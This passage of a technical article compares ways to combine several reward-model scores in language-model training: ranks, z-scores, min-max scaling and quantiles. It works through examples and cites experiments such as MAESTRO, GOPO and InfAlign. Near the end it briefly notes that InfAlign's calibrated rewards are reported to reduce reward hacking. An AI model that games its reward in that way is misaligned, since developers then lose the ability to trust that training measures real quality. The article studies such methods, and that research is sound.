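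If the 9.0 comes from a flaw in the reward model, ranks limit the damage, because A gets the top helpfulness rank whether its score is 9.0 or 90. Z-scores are also bounded. In a group of $G$ responses, none can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 here. A's z-score is almost there already, so raising its score to 90 would hardly change anything. Under z-scoring, the outlier does most of its harm by squeezing the other responses' helpfulness z-scores into a range of 0.06.

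This squeezing can make a response fall behind another when its own score improves. If A's helpfulness were 1.3 instead of 9.0, the z-scores on the two rewards would mirror each other and all four responses would tie. Raising it to 9.0 puts D ahead of A, because A's large lead shrinks D's penalty for coming last in helpfulness. Ranks avoid this only by ignoring A's improvement altogether.

Ranks also magnify trivial differences. A continuous reward's ranks cover the full range even when the reward barely varies, so such a reward can disrupt training just as it can under z-scoring within each group. Setting a minimum standard deviation doesn't help, because ranks don't preserve the original spread. A developer could instead treat scores within, say, 0.2 points of each other as ties. In the example, B, C and D would then share a helpfulness rank of 2, the sums would be 5, 4, 5 and 6, and D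 would win.

Min-max scaling divides by the distance between two endpoints. If the developer knows a reward's true bounds, this divisor stays constant, and so does the exchange rate between rewards. Bradley-Terry scores have no bounds, so the developer has to take the endpoints from a sample, and the range usually grows with sample size. For normally distributed scores, the range averages about 2.1 standard deviations with four responses and 3.5 with 16. If the endpoints come from many different prompts, the prompt-dependent term $c(x)$ also affects the scaled scores again.

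### Ties and added responses

A pass-or-fail reward produces many ties, so the gap between the scores of passing and failing responses depends on the rule for ties. The table shows this gap for a large group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Success rate | Ties share their average position | A tie counts as a win | A tie counts as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
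| 95% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Matrenok and colleagues count ties as wins in their definition. They intend it for nearly continuous rewards and handle rewards with only a few possible values separately, because the quantiles of such rewards are not uniform.

With shared positions, a pass is always worth 0.50 more than a failure, so the coefficient stays fixed as the model masters the reward, whereas under z-scoring it grows. When the reward is combined with an uncorrelated continuous reward of the same weight, its share of the total variance falls from 43% at a success rate of 50% to 12% at 95%. Breaking ties at random would be worse than any of these rules, because it would reward some passing responses over others for no reason.

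Adding ranks is the same procedure as the Borda count, a voting method, with rewards as the voters and responses as the candidates. It shares the Borda count's best-known weakness, which is that a new response can reverse the order of two others.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted ranks, X and Y only | Weighted ranks with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1.0 | **2.8** | 3.8 |
| Y | 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | **4.4** |
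| Z | 1 | 1.5 | | 2.6 |

Z has the lowest total, but it falls between X and Y on harmlessness, which doubles the distance between their harmlessness ranks. Z-scoring within the group would also reverse the order of X and Y, because adding Z changes both standard deviations. Quantiles against a fixed reference sample avoid this problem because a response's value does not depend on the model's other responses.

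### A rank-like score for choosing what to train on

No published experiment seems to compare ranks with z-scores for several separately trained reward models in language model training. The closest paper with such reward models is *Which Preferences to Train On?*, which uses a rank-like score for a more limited purpose.

Its method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow weights in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". A second component, the adversary, samples the weights used in training from a probability distribution, which it shifts towards those on which the model currently does worst. The size and direction of each shift depend on the rewards, so a reward with larger numbers would dominate the shifts.

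To prevent this, the adversary compares each of eight responses with the other seven. With $B=8$ for the number of responses and $\tau$ for the sharpness of the comparison, the score on one reward is

$$\tilde r_j=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{l\ne j}\sigma\big(\tau(r_j-r_l)\big)$$

As $\tau$ grows, each term approaches 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the score approaches the rank. When $\tau$ is small, the logistic function is nearly straight over the range of the differences. The score is then approximately

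$$\tilde r_j\approx\frac12+\frac{\tau}{4}\,\frac{B}{B-1}\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the eight scores. This only centers the reward. Every reward has the same slope, so differences in scale remain.

Both $\tau$ and the raw spreads of two rewards therefore affect how far the score equalizes them. Suppose the rewards are uncorrelated and normally distributed, with spreads of 2.0 and 0.5 over a large batch. The reward with the larger spread would account for about 94% of the variance with raw scores and 50% with exact ranks. With this score, its share would be about 90% at $\tau=0.5$, 82% at $\tau=1$, 69% at $\tau=2$ and 55% at $\tau=5$. The team used $\tau=1$, which in this example is much closer to raw scores than to ranks. The eight responses also answer different prompts, so their order can depend on $c(x)$.

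The team tested the score in two ways, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the base model. It first replaced the score with min-max scaling, which required knowing each reward's range in advance. As noted earlier, the two methods gave similar curves for helpfulness against harmlessness and against humor on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The team then varied $\tau$ from 0.5 to 5 on those two pairs and on a summarization task, and the curves again stayed close. On harmlessness against helpfulness, moderate values spread the results somewhat more evenly than $\tau=5$ did, but the other two pairs showed no consistent order among the values.

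These results provide little evidence about using ranks as a reward, because the language model trained on the weighted sum of raw scores throughout. They do suggest that the adversary can handle rewards on different scales. In a separate test on Anthropic's data, replacing the adversary with fixed distributions over weights substantially changed the curve for humor against helpfulness, so the choice of practice weights mattered. The paper concludes that the rank-like score only removes the need to know each reward's range and is not the source of the gains.

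The same paper describes MO-ODPO, an earlier method that discards distances only after adding the rewards. It samples two responses, adds up each one's weighted rewards and trains the model to prefer the response with the higher total. The size of the gap between the totals doesn't matter, but the scales of the rewards still do. With uncorrelated, normally distributed rewards whose spreads are 2.0 and 0.5, the reward with the larger spread would decide 84% of the pairs on which the two disagree. MO-ODPO therefore rescales each reward to roughly 0 to 1 before adding. To balance the rewards through ranking, the developer has to rank each one separately rather than rank their total.

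### Ordinal scores for a checklist

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinal method with raw scores for several criteria at once, although a single judge model scores all of them. The judge's score is its log-odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. The ordinal method, RLVR², turns these scores into wins, ties and losses between responses, fits a Bradley-Terry model for each criterion and averages the results.

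The table shows how often each method put a whole group of responses in the right order, with responses that meet more criteria ranked higher. Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B served as judges on two datasets.

| Method | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Ordinal (RLVR²) | 66.0% | 13.8% | 84.7% | 38.8% |
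| Raw scores, clipped | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

The ordinal method did worse than the raw scores in three of the four settings, and much worse in one. One likely reason is that a criterion is either met or not, but the judge's scores still differ slightly when every response meets it. An ordinal method then ranks the responses from best to worst by those slight differences.

In this comparison, Fan and colleagues tested a linear rescaling related to z-scores, but not z-scores themselves. They used the true labels to give every criterion the same average gap between responses that met it and responses that did not. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies that criterion's noise. With Mistral as the judge, the rescaling lowered the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 12.4% on RubricHub-6. The ordinal method did worse than this rescaling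 on one dataset and better on the other.

Their own method keeps distances in the middle of the range and limits the extremes. It splits all the scores for a prompt into a low and a high cluster and clips every score to the interval between the two clusters' medians. Training Mistral-7B with GRPO on rewards from this method raised its average score on WritingBench, a writing test with a scale of 10 to 100, from 43.3 to 52.2. Training on raw scores raised it to 45.8. The training test did not include ranks or separate z-scores.

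Using one interval for all criteria makes sense here because they share a judge and a unit, which separately trained reward models do not. In the four-response example, the outlier of 9.0 would be the only score in the high cluster, so the method would leave it unchanged.

### Evidence from single rewards

The remaining experiments each train on one reward, so they cannot show how ranks change the balance between rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's z-scores with evenly spaced advantages. The best of $G$ responses gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the response with rank $\rho$ gets

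$$A=2-\frac{4(\rho-1)}{G-1}$$

They argue that a reward model trained on comparisons learns which answer is better more reliably than it learns how much better. This is a claim about how well real reward models fit, since the size of a score gap does carry information in a well-fitted Bradley-Terry model. They also want to amplify small but reliable differences, but under the Bradley-Terry model small differences are the least reliable.

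The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat, sampling eight responses per prompt. They then used GPT-5 to compare the models' responses with those of models trained with GRPO for the same number of steps. At the end of training, the rank-based version won between 49% and 59% of comparisons, depending on the model, the task and the randomness of sampling. It often reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

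Larger updates may explain part of this. The mean squared advantage is 1 under GRPO and $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ under the rank formula, or about 1.7 for eight responses, and the paper states a single learning rate. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio and link it to a faster rise in KL divergence. When they compared the final GRPO model with an earlier rank-trained checkpoint that had the same validation reward, the rank-trained model won only 50 to 53% of the time. That looks more like faster training than a better result. Spacing the eight advantages from 1.53 to −1.53 would have equalized the size of the updates and isolated the effect of using ranks.

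The range a developer chooses for the ranks can also make updates smaller. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, spaces the ranks from 1 to −1, so its advantages have a standard deviation of 0.60 instead of 1. The team had first kept z-scores because ranks discard how strongly a joke was preferred. The z-scores were strongly skewed, with a few jokes far above the rest, and switching to ranks moved the median from −0.48 to 0.

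Matrenok and colleagues use quantiles for a different reason. The exact optimum under a KL penalty contains the normalizer $Z(x)$, which is usually too hard to estimate. For normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. For a uniform reward the answer is exact:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

Knowing $Z$ makes it possible to train on stored responses one at a time, by fitting each response's log-probability to its value under the optimal policy. It also gives $\beta$ the same meaning for every prompt and reward model. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of a top response's probability to a median one's by about 150.

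On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached 30.2%, but the two algorithms differ in more than the transform. The formula for $Z$ does not carry over directly to several rewards, because a sum of quantiles is not uniformly distributed. If the rewards are independent, $Z$ is a product of similar terms, but rewards that conflict are not independent. Taking the quantile of the weighted sum of raw rewards would restore the formula but leave the original imbalance in place.

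*InfAlign* (2024) uses the same kind of quantile, which it calls a calibrated reward, and reports that using it reduces reward hacking. It then applies a second function, chosen to suit how the developer will select answers when the model is in use. If scores are continuous, their quantiles on the starting model's responses have the same distribution for every reward model, so applying the same second function to each reward keeps their spreads equal on those responses.

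With several rewards, a developer could use the logarithm as that second function, though none of these experiments tested this. If the rewards are independent, the sum of log-quantiles is the log-probability that a response matches or beats separately drawn reference responses on every quality. Like the log-sigmoid sum, this would act as a logical AND, but it wouldn't depend on the scale of the raw scores.
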